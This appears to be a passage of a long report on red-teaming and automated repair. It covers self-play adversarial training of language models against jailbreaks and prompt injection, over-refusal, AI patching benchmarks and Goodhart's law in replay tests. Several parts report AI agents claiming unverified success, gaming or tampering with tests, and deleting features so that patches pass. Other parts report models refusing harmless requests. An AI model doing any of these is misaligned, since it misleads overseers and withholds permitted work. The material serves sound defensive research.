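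Newer models do not always score higher. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released to ChatGPT users in October, resisted 97.13% and 95.80% of indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 2.94% for the older GPT-5.6 Luna, so it resisted about 97.06%. If OpenAI did not change the test, the newer Luna was slightly easier to attack than the older one.

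### A theorem about self-play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a self-play method, Self-RedTeam, and a theorem that motivates it. The paper treats red-teaming as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model gives the exchange a score *r* between −1 and 1. The defender aims for a high score and the attacker for a low one. A plain refusal scores 0, and any score of at least 0 counts as safe.

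A Nash equilibrium is a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, if training reaches one, the defender will score at least 0 on every possible prompt, which means the judge will rate every answer as safe.

Let *v* be the average score at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by switching strategies. The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so *v* must be at least 0. The attacker could switch to any single prompt, so no prompt can score below *v*. Every prompt therefore scores at least 0.

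The argument is valid, but its guarantee is limited. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 on every prompt, so it meets the theorem's standard of safety but is useless. Such a defender can be part of an equilibrium if, for some prompt, no answer scores better than a refusal. And if the defender's answers vary from run to run, the argument applies only to the average score for each prompt. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten could still average above 0 if the other nine answers score well.

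The theorem also assumes a simpler game than the one Liu and colleagues used for training. They added rewards for keeping to a set format and, for the attacker, for preserving the intent of the prompt it was rewriting. Neither reward reduces the other side's reward, so the game used in training was not exactly zero-sum. Their main version also mixed in ordinary training on conversations.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to reach in practice, and their experiments suggest that training did not reach one. They started from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, that someone had modified to stop refusing requests. A single model played both roles, rewriting 26,000 seed prompts as the attacker and answering the rewritten prompts as the defender. Half the seeds were harmless, so that the defender would also lose points for needless refusals.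 The table shows results on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that got through.

| Model | Attack success on harmful requests | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, refusals removed | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Meta's official version | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Training on a fixed set of attacks | 43.2% | 89.4% |
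| Self-play | 24.0% | 80.6% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% |

After self-play, attacks still succeeded 24.0% of the time on one set of known jailbreaks and 39.6% on another. That is a large improvement on the starting model and on training with fixed attacks, but it is far from guaranteeing that attacks will fail. At a true equilibrium with an accurate judge, attack success should be close to zero.

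One reason may be that the attacker was too weak. The theorem assumes an attacker that would find any prompt that works, but this one only rewrote the seeds it received, in a single turn. Because both roles shared the same weights, teaching the defender to refuse also made the attacker sometimes refuse to attack. Liu and colleagues welcome this as a safety feature because it makes the finished model harder to misuse, but in a find-and-fix loop it means the attacker finds fewer flaws. OpenAI avoids the problem by keeping GPT-Red separate from the defender models.

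The last premise is that the judge is right. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Even a perfect equilibrium would only guarantee answers that WildGuard accepts. If WildGuard consistently misses some kind of harmful answer, the defender isn't penalized for giving it and the attacker isn't rewarded for eliciting it, so more training would not correct the mistake.

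### Training the judge as well

One response is to improve the judge during training. In *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three models take turns learning, first the attacker, then the defender, then the judge. The judge sorts answers into three classes. The defender loses a point for an unsafe answer, gets nothing for a plain refusal, and gains a point for a safe answer that also helps the user. A refusal thus earns the same as in the theorem of Liu and colleagues, but the defender has a clear reason to do better than refuse.

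The judge is trained on the exchanges that the other two models produce. Several other models label each exchange, first for safety and then for usefulness, and the majority label is used as the correct answer. This needs almost no human labelling, and the judge is trained on new kinds of attack as they appear. But if most of the voting models make the same mistake, the judge is trained on the wrong label.

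Both the defender and the attacker improved. For a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, attack success fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on the benchmark JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another, AIR-Bench. The attacker's success rate against a fixed 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rose from about 22% to 68%. GPT-5.2, a model from outside the loop, judged which of these attacks had worked, which kept the scores comparable between rounds.

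The evidence for the judge is weaker. Its accuracy rose steadily on a test of 3,000 examples, but Tan and colleagues included only answers that two automated labeling methods agreed on, then added expert checks. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the borderline cases, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. The test therefore does not show whether training the judge fixes the errors that an attacker or defender could exploit.

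### Over-refusal and lost ability

The most visible side effect of adversarial training is over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble attacks. Among the trained models in Liu and colleagues' experiment, those that blocked more harmful requests also answered fewer harmless ones. Self-play blocked about 19 percentage points more of the harmful requests than training on fixed attacks did, but answered about 9 points fewer of the harmless lookalikes. The version without private reasoning blocked the largest share of harmful requests, but it also refused more than half of the harmless ones. Letting the model reason before answering evidently helped it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

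Over-refusal takes a different form in agents. Suppose the office worker tells the email assistant to do what a colleague asks in her latest message. The instruction is now in an email, as a planted one would be, but the worker wants the assistant to follow it. A model that has learned to distrust all instructions in emails will fail at this task. OpenAI has seen a related mistake in its GPT-6 models, which sometimes treated obstacles in a test as prompt injections. OpenAI raised this as a problem for interpreting the test and did not attribute it to adversarial training, though that is one plausible cause.

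OpenAI tries to prevent over-refusal by rewarding the model for finishing the user's task. In July, OpenAI said its tests found that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and showed no sign of resisting attacks by refusing legitimate requests. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures for this, so readers cannot check how large a change the tests would have detected. OpenAI also published a chart in which Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is more helpful with legitimate ones. This is better evidence and suggests that a developer with enough resources can reduce both kinds of error at once. However, the chart covers sensitive requests from users, not instructions in emails or web pages.

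Training can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. Liu and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, which is true of the knowledge and reasoning scores. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about things like format and length, the score fell from 73.8% to 59.2% with self-play. Without the added training on conversations, it fell to 40.9%, and the answers became much shorter. In TriPlay-RL, the largest model lost only about one point on IFEval and kept its scores in mathematics, science and coding. Tan and colleagues suggest that rewarding helpful answers above plain refusals explains this. That is plausible, but the two studies used different starting models and methods, so the comparison can't confirm it. These benchmarks also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

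### No patch to read

Adversarial training makes small changes to a huge number of numerical weights, and no identifiable part of them is the fix. A reviewer therefore can't read the fix as they could read the lines a programmer changed to fix an SQL injection. GPT-5.6 also learned from many other tasks in the same training, so no two models differ only in the repair. A reviewer can inspect the attacks, the scoring rules and the model's behaviour on tests, but has to infer from these what the model learned.

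This makes it hard to tell how far a repair extends. The email assistant may have learned to distrust any instruction from a stranger, or only instructions phrased like those in its training. In either case, it would resist the original message if tested on it again. Later training can also unintentionally weaken an earlier repair, so developers have to keep old attacks and rerun them on each new model. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

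A bad repair is also hard to undo. Engineers can usually remove a faulty software patch and keep the rest of the program, but if a retrained assistant starts refusing to summarise contracts, they can't remove only the training that caused it. They have to either go back to an earlier model and lose the retrained model's other improvements, or train again and hope the new version keeps the repair without the side effect.

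## Fixing the code around the model: evidence from automated program repair

A patch to code avoids some of the problems of retraining because engineers can read and undo it. Researchers have also studied automated program repair, in which software writes such patches, for much longer than they have studied the repair of AI models. Most of their evidence comes from software with no AI in it, but it is still relevant because much of an agent is ordinary software. In the email assistant, the function that sends mail, the permission checks and the confirmation click are all code that a fixer could change.

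### How a fixer repairs code

RvB, the loop in which a red agent attacks and a blue agent repairs, uses a simple version of the procedure. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the blue agent received the pharmacy application's source code and the red agent's report, which named the vulnerable file and quoted the faulty code. The blue agent located the fault, wrote a patch as a list of lines to remove and add, and applied it. It then restarted the application to check that the service still ran and that the attack no longer worked. If the repair failed, it could try again up to three times.

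Many fixers start with less information. Fuzzing may produce only an input that crashes the program and a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when it crashed. Meta (2025) published a basic fixer for such cases along with AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for automated repair. The fixer collects the source code of the functions in the trace and asks a language model to identify the cause and rewrite one of them. It then compiles the patched program and replays the crashing input. If either step fails, the fixer gives the model the error message and has it try again. After a few failures, the fixer starts over with a clean context so that the model doesn't stay stuck on a wrong idea. One model produced 73 patches this way, 44 of them on the first attempt. Newer fixers can search the whole codebase and usually also run the project's own tests.

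Locating the fault is often the hardest step, because a program can crash far from the mistake that caused it. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, which runs programs written in Ruby. The mruby compiler translates a program into instructions, and a second component carries them out. When a function call has many arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes failed to do this, and the second component then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it should not have. The crash report pointed only to the second component.

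The developers corrected the number in the compiler, but an AI agent added a check at the point of the crash. The agent's patch stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments were still vulnerable, and some inputs that never caused a crash still gave wrong results. In the terms used earlier, the patch was plausible but not correct.

### RvB's results

Both agents in RvB ran on the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and neither received training between rounds. Only the state of the target carried over, including each patch. The blue agent's success rate reached 80% in the third round, overtaking the cooperative set-up that Huang and colleagues used for comparison, and 90% in the fifth. Meanwhile, the red agent's total successful exploits rose from five to seven. Huang and colleagues conclude that the contest made both sides more effective. That may be right, but there were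 only ten vulnerabilities, so the rise from 80% to 90% represents one extra repair.

The 90% is also a rate of plausible fixes. The functionality test checked for problems such as server errors and missing interfaces, so a patch that made the pharmacy application miscalculate a total could have passed.

The guardrail experiment is closer to repairing an AI system, although the blue agent changed written rules rather than the model's weights. Over four rounds, the share of attacks the guardrail stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns the red agent needed for a successful attack rose from 1.5 to about 11. Later versions of the guardrail also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, so the new rules had not undone the old ones.

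Huang and colleagues then tried the guardrail on jailbreak collections from outside the loop. On one, JailbreakBench, the share of attacks it stopped rose from 96% to 99%. This is weak evidence that the repairs generalise, since the original guardrail already stopped nearly everything. The red agent's own attacks were much harder to stop, and more than half still worked at the end.

### How many plausible fixes are correct

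AutoPatchBench gave an early measure of the gap between plausible and correct fixes. In April 2025, Meta ran its basic fixer with several language models on 113 flaws in C and C++ programs, each caused by code in a single function. For about 60% of the flaws, the fixer produced a patch that compiled and stopped the original crash. Meta then tested the patches with ten minutes of fuzzing and a differential test, which compares the patched program's internal state with that of the developers' fixed version. Only 5% to 11% of the flaws had a patch that also passed both tests.

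Security experts also compared 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing with the developers' own fixes, and judged just five correct. The differential test passed those five, along with seven that the experts rejected. Even this fairly demanding automated check was therefore wrong about seven of the 12 patches it approved, though it did screen out 32 bad ones.

Fixers have improved a lot since then. The clearest comparison uses 63 vulnerabilities from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for automated security systems run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Experts wrote them for the competition, so no model could have learned the fixes from public code. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a model from early 2025. The agent produced 53 patches that passed every automated check. Reviewers found 20 of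 them wrong, which left 33 correct fixes for the 63 vulnerabilities.

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (Team Atlanta, 2026) repeats the test with newer tools. Team Atlanta, a Georgia Tech group that had competed in AIxCC, built ten configurations from four agent frameworks and five models. Each agent received the code, a crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts. After each attempt, a program applied the patch, compiled the code, ran the project's tests and replayed the crash, then returned any error to the agent. The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them.

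The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and the weakest about 36. Among patches that passed every automated check, about 20% were wrong for the best configurations and about 40% for the weakest. Even with the best configurations, a loop that relied on these checks would accept roughly 11 incorrect fixes for every 45 correct ones.

Across all ten configurations, 145 patches passed the checks but were wrong. Team Atlanta sorted them by type of error, and the counts add up to more than 145 because some patches had several errors.

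| Error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check for a missing value, with an early exit that skips later processing |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 | A bigger block of memory in place of a corrected size calculation |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 | A size limit that still allows huge memory requests |
| Misused a function or data type | 15 | Trusting a length that the attacker controls |
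| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 | Restricting a dangerous feature that should be off entirely |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect patch |

The largest group of incorrect patches damaged the program, even though each had passed the project's own tests. Tests of ordinary use can therefore miss a lot, even in established projects with carefully written tests. Most of the other incorrect patches left at least part of the flaw in place.

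Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few patches between agents may be chance. The improvement from 33 to about 45 is larger than that, and was measured on the same vulnerabilities with the same procedure. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework. The team also ran several agents and had another model pick the best of the patches that passed the checks. Its picks generally matched or beat the best single agent's patches. Choosing among more than three candidates brought no reliable gain. Comparing patches side by side probably makes a clumsy one easier to spot, but this can't help if every candidate is wrong.

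A fixer can also become more reliable by submitting fewer patches. According to *SoK*, two of the more accurate systems that competed in AIxCC got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. A third system got none wrong, which *SoK* attributes partly to strict filtering, including five minutes of fuzzing after each patch. In a find-and-fix loop, stricter filtering would accept fewer wrong patches but leave more cases for people.

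### The dispute over complex flaws

The AIxCC vulnerabilities covered many kinds of software, and their designers did not try to make them hard to patch. In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password published a study of hard-to-patch flaws, and its bleak results led to a public argument.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) covers six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix involved several files, functions or code paths. Four vulnerabilities were in conventional software (the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the Exim mail server and the ActiveMQ messaging system). The other two were in software for AI systems. One affected Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, where a prompt injection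 could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The other affected Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications.

The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model tried to fix each vulnerability under three sets of conditions, from a single attempt to free exploration, and with nine prompts. Some prompts contained wrong information, to imitate the mistaken bug reports developers sometimes receive. Mierczuk and colleagues ran each combination 20 times, which produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

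1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080. Only 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the application behaved, and 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile, because they blocked the way to the dangerous code without making that code safe. For Spring AI, both models often escaped certain characters in the user's input, marking them so that the program would read them as plain text. A sound repair would have switched to a restricted component for evaluating the input.

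#### Criticism of the test conditions

The security consultancy Trail of Bits replied on 15 September that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching. It had an interest in the dispute because it works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, which repairs open-source software, and the 1Password paper had criticised two of that project's patches. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises its objections, which were that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the task.

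The 86% is compatible with the 26.0% because blocking the supplied exploit is only a replay test, whereas a clean fix has to close every known route to the flaw and keep the application's behaviour intact. As Wheeler points out, Trail of Bits acknowledged that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. The objection about prompts is stronger, because runs in which the fixer was told not to test its work show little about how well a carefully run fixer performs.

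By 1Password's count, the rate of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompts contained only vetted, correct information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, and was 15% when they contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Misleading prompts explain part of the poor result, but most patches failed even with good guidance. The default reasoning settings may explain more, but 1Password's results can't show how much.

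#### Criticism of the grading

A second set of objections concerns how 1Password judged the patches. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and 1Password averaged the grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes the paper at length, points out that these grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. The graders also used the official fixes as an answer key, and the one for the Linux kernel contained a small bug that its maintainers corrected soon afterwards. The models reproduced that bug in 248 of their Linux patches, and the graders flagged it in only 24.

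These errors make the study less trustworthy, but correcting them would not raise the models' success rate. If the graders had scored all 224 unnoticed cases as clean fixes, correcting the mistake would lower the overall rate from 26.0% to about 22%. The blog post describes a similar problem with Chrome, where graders passed as clean many patches that moved the vulnerability to another part of the code. The objections about test conditions suggest a well-run fixer would do better than 26.0%, but the known grading errors suggest the models in this test did somewhat worse. Nobody has measured how far the two effects offset each other.

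The blog post's evidence doesn't support its charge of disinformation, because the paper disclosed the grading problems. Its criticism that the study has no human baseline is stronger. Without one, we can't tell whether 26.0% is a poor result for vulnerabilities this hard. Human fixes can fail too, as the kernel maintainers' first one did.

In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticises the FLAWED paper for claiming that there was very little prior work, though AutoPatchBench was an obvious example, and for describing comments from three industry colleagues as peer review. Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee, asked for a correction or a retraction.

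#### What remains after the October revision

1Password revised the work on 26 October 2026. It narrowed the claim in the title to "complex, novel vulnerabilities" and conceded that its test conditions may have restricted what the patching tools could do. The headline figures did not change (山下, 2026, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*).

1Password stated on its research page that 54% "of AI-generated patches" either fail to fix a vulnerability or add a new one, without mentioning how hard the six cases were. Six deliberately difficult vulnerabilities cannot support a claim about AI patches in general, and Team Atlanta got much better results on a wider range of flaws. The paper's 4.5% rate of newly introduced vulnerabilities is also unreliable, because the graders missed most of the Linux cases.

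The finding about wrong guidance is more robust. According to 山下, the rate of clean fixes was 24.7% when the prompt did not suggest a fix and fell to 7.4% when it suggested a plausible but wrong one. Some agents kept following the suggestion even after their own tools had found evidence against it. Even the critical blog post says that confident but wrong guidance sharply lowers the fix rate, though it questions the exact figures because the grading was noisy. This matters for find-and-fix loops because the fixer's guidance comes from the attacker. The attacker may demonstrate a real flaw but misdiagnose its cause, and the fixer may then do worse than with no diagnosis.

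The claim that models often fail to fully repair complex vulnerabilities also remains credible, mainly because a separate study with better checks reached a similar conclusion.

### Harder tests and memorised fixes

Shen and colleagues published PatchBench in September 2026. It contains 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In every task, as in the mruby case, the developers' fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. PatchBench tests patches by running the program instead of using a model to judge them.

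For each flaw, fuzzing generates two further sets of inputs. The first set, usually dozens of variations, triggers the same crash in the flawed program, and a patch must prevent the crash on every input. The second set is harmless, and the patched program must give the same output on these inputs as a reference version that the researchers repaired by hand. The patch must also pass the project's tests.

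The best of the 11 agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks, stopped every variation in 81.7%, and met all the conditions in 59.2%. On average across the agents, counting only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task lifted the best agent's score by only about two percentage points, so the failures were not mainly due to a lack of time or money.

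Some of the best agent's patches stopped the original crash but still failed. About half of these followed the pattern in the mruby example, where a local check near the crash did not cover other routes to the same flaw. Some patches by other agents deleted the crashing code, along with the feature it served.

The checks appear to be fair. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only the comparison of outputs, and when Shen and colleagues read them, all 18 were wrong. But about 7% of the Codex patches that passed had left part of the cause unrepaired, and excluding them would lower the 59.2% to about 55%. The flaws were chosen for being hard to locate, so ordinary ones should be easier. GPT-5.6 Sol is also older than the GPT-6 models that OpenAI began releasing in September, so the best current agents may do better.

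A working loop could not use this test in full, because the test compares the patch with a correct repair, which the loop would not have. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one instead. That would reveal accidental changes, but it would also flag changes that a correct repair has to make.

PatchBench also tries to deal with memorisation. Many benchmarks use old vulnerabilities whose fixes are public, so a model may reproduce a fix from its training data without understanding the flaw. To estimate how often this happens, Shen and colleagues compared AI patches with the developers' originals on SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 tasks, using a similarity score that ignores comments and other superficial differences. About 25% of the agents' patches scored as probable copies, compared with 11% when the same models worked without an agent framework.

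A model can produce a fix much like the developers' without remembering theirs, because many security fixes are short and two competent programmers may well write the same missing check in the same place. Agents can explore the code and test their work, so they should arrive at the developers' solution more often than a model that sees only an extract, whether or not they remember it. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps models recall the fix, but their data fit either explanation. For PatchBench, they avoided the problem by moving each old flaw into a newer version of its project and changing the surrounding code so that the original fix no longer worked there. Near-copies of the original fixes then almost disappeared.

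### Finding and fixing together

All of these fixers were given a flaw that someone else had confirmed, but in a full loop the system has to find the flaw first. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested both finding and fixing on 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects, again in C and C++. In the easier version, an agent received a crashing input and the crash log and only had to write the patch. In the harder version, it received only the code and had to find a flaw, produce an input that demonstrated it, and repair it. A patch succeeded if it stopped the crash and the project's tests still passed.

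| Model | Repaired the flaw when given the finding | Found a flaw | Found and repaired a flaw | Repair also stopped the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Agents had more trouble finding flaws than repairing them. Once an agent had found a flaw, it produced a passing repair more than 90% of the time, a higher rate than the same models achieved with findings they were given. One likely reason is that the flaws an agent can find by itself are easier to repair. Another is that the patch had to stop only the crash the agent had produced. The last column shows that agents usually repaired something other than the vulnerability the benchmark's designers intended. Those repairs were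 still useful, but a loop with a high reported repair rate may have left the most important flaw unfixed.

Shi and colleagues note that a small fraction of the successful patches only added a shallow guard at the point of the crash, and they advise treating AI patches as candidates for review. They didn't measure correctness as Team Atlanta and Shen and colleagues did, so the repair rates in the table are rates of plausible fixes. They also found that agents sometimes claimed success for patches the agents had never verified. These claims didn't affect the benchmark results because the benchmark ran its own checks and stopped agents from editing the tests. A find-and-fix loop needs the same separation between the agent and the checks on its patches.

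Their results on memorisation look different from those of Shen and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 found and repaired flaws at almost the same rate whether they had become public before or after its training data ended (19.4% against 18.8%). For GPT-5.2 the rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, which was not statistically significant but is too large a drop to rule out an effect. These rates measure the whole task, in which finding the flaw is the hard part, so both sets of results can be true if memory helps agents write patches but does little to help them find flaws.

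### What carries over to AI systems

The evidence applies most directly to the code and tools around a model. Suppose the attacker shows that a planted message can make the email assistant forward a contract to an outside address. A fixer might add the confirmation click to the forwarding function and forget that the assistant can also attach a file to a reply. The fix would pass the replay, but the assistant could still send the contract out by attaching it to a reply. This is the same mistake as in the mruby patch, and the remedy is the same. The fixer should put the check in the code that all outgoing mail passes through.

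The exact rates are less certain to carry over, even for this kind of code. AutoPatchBench, PatchBench and *CyberGym-E2E* all use memory errors in C and C++, which are convenient to study because they can crash the program. An assistant that sends a contract to the wrong person does not crash, so a loop for agents needs a different check, such as the outbox check. Shi and colleagues say their framework could accept any check a program can run. The nearest direct evidence comes from Gemini CLI and Spring AI in 1Password's study, but the rate of clean fixes varied considerably among the study's six vulnerabilities, so the 26.0% average is not a reliable guide to those two.

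The evidence is much weaker for learned behaviour. A model that obeys a planted message produces no stack trace, and no single line of code is at fault, so the fixer can't begin by locating the error. Software repair rates are therefore almost no guide to how often retraining succeeds. RvB's guardrail falls between software and learned behaviour, since its rules are readable but have to cover endless rewordings of an attack. Its 45% figure came from one small experiment.

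The typical mistakes of code fixers have counterparts in retraining. A model that resists only one attack's wording is like a program with a local check that stops one crash, and over-refusal is like a patch that breaks normal behaviour.

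## The replay test and what happens when it becomes the target

A local check near the crash and a correct repair both pass the replay test, which can't distinguish them because it covers only one known input. A failed replay is much more informative than a pass. If the planted email still makes the assistant send out the contract, the repair is inadequate, whatever other tests it has passed.

### What a pass proves

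*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) calls replay checks "complete but not sound", using terms from programming language theory. Replay is complete because every correct repair passes it, since removing the flaw also stops the original attack. A repair that fails is therefore wrong. A sound test would pass only correct repairs, but replay also passes a local check that stops the attack and leaves the flaw in place.

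With a trained model, even the replay test's completeness depends on what counts as a correct fix. Developers might accept a retrained assistant that obeyed the planted email once in 10,000 runs, but it could still fail a replay by chance.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment shows that replay can miss differences in patch quality that experts notice. They compared their repair agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They replayed the original crash, ran each project's tests, and replayed fuzzer-generated variants of the crash. The agents did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, on any of these checks. Both agents produced a plausible fix for 144 of the vulnerabilities, and experts compared these pairs without knowing which agent had written which patch. The experts preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged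 the other 37 pairs equal. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Kumushi's developers ran the comparison, so the size of its lead deserves some caution, but the result still counts against replay.

A clean replay means even less if the test itself has broken. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records three outcomes: the attack worked, the repair blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. A timeout or a failed build is inconclusive and earns the fixer no credit. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) requires the attack to fail on the patched program and work again once its system removes the patch. If the attack fails both times, something other than the patch stopped it. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be to run the planted email against the old and new models in the same test environment.

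### How many clean replays are enough

A retrained model that still obeys the planted email 5% of the time will pass 20 replays in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A developer can also start with an unacceptable success rate, *r*, and calculate how many clean replays, *n*, would rule out that rate or a higher one at 95% confidence. A model with rate *r* must have at most a 5% chance of producing *n* clean replays in a row, so (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*), or roughly 3/*r* when *r* is small.

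| Success rate to rule out | Clean replays needed |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures allow no failures at all. If the developer tolerates one failure, ruling out a 1% rate takes 473 replays.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the settings make the model give the same answer every time, 299 replays provide no more information than one. The result also applies only to that exact email, so more replays won't show how the model responds to the same request in different words.

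The calculation also assumes that the loop tests only one candidate. Suppose the fixer trains up to five models in turn, the attack still works on each one 5% of the time, and the loop accepts the first to survive 20 replays. The chance that the loop accepts a vulnerable model is then about 89%, because the fixer gets five attempts at the same test.

### Goodhart's law

Those retries are a small example of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the usual wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart's original version was narrower. He wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. A clean replay may be a good sign of a correct fix as long as nobody is aiming for clean replays, but a loop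 that selects or rewards repairs for passing the replay may weaken that connection.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. In a find-and-fix loop, the goal is a correct fix and the measure is the replay result.

In the regressional variant, the candidates with the best scores tend to have been luckier than the rest, because every imperfect measure contains some noise. The lucky model in the example above is no better than the other four. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this variant with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and considers it the easiest to beat, because one can estimate the luck and discount the score. A loop could check for luck by replaying the attack against the model it has chosen. The lucky model would survive another 20 replays only 36% of the time.

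The extremal variant arises when the search for high scores reaches unusual cases where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A programmer who stops a crash has often dealt with at least part of its cause. But a program that tries thousands of edits will reach patches that few programmers would consider, such as deleting the feature that crashes, and for those patches a clean replay is no evidence of a repair.

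Causal failures happen when someone changes the measure without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters students' marks instead of teaching them. A fixer would do this if it added a rule blocking the exact wording of the planted email. The email worked because the model obeyed strangers, so the rule would remove a symptom of that flaw without fixing the flaw itself.

The adversarial variant requires another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. A fixer rewarded for each clean replay has a similar incentive to produce clean replays by any available means, including tampering with the test. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial effects out of its results because its models were too weak for such strategies, but it said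 later models might be capable of them. Current agents can edit files, so Iranmanesh and colleagues copy the attack files before each repair attempt and restore any that the fixer has changed.

Replay tries only one input, so it would misjudge some patches even if the fixer had never seen that input. A developer can measure this error rate and allow for it. But when fixers are optimised to pass replay, the error rate rises as they get better at passing, so a rate measured on last year's fixer may be far too low for this year's. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point in general terms when they say that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure.

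The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial variant is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. On that view, the lucky model shows only that a weak test lets bad candidates through if there are enough of them. The objection is reasonable, but a loop needs safeguards against luck whatever we call the problem.

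The damage also depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats the measure as the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, where very large ones are extremely rare, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result. This model doesn't apply directly to a replay, which gives only a pass or a fail. Still, deleting a feature resembles one of the very large errors, because the patch gets the highest possible score but repairs nothing.

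### Patches that passed by deleting code

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem long before language models wrote patches. Early systems such as GenProg edited a faulty program in many ways and kept a version that passed the tests, so the same tests guided the search and decided whether it had succeeded. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers mostly reported how many patches passed the tests and seldom measured how many were correct.

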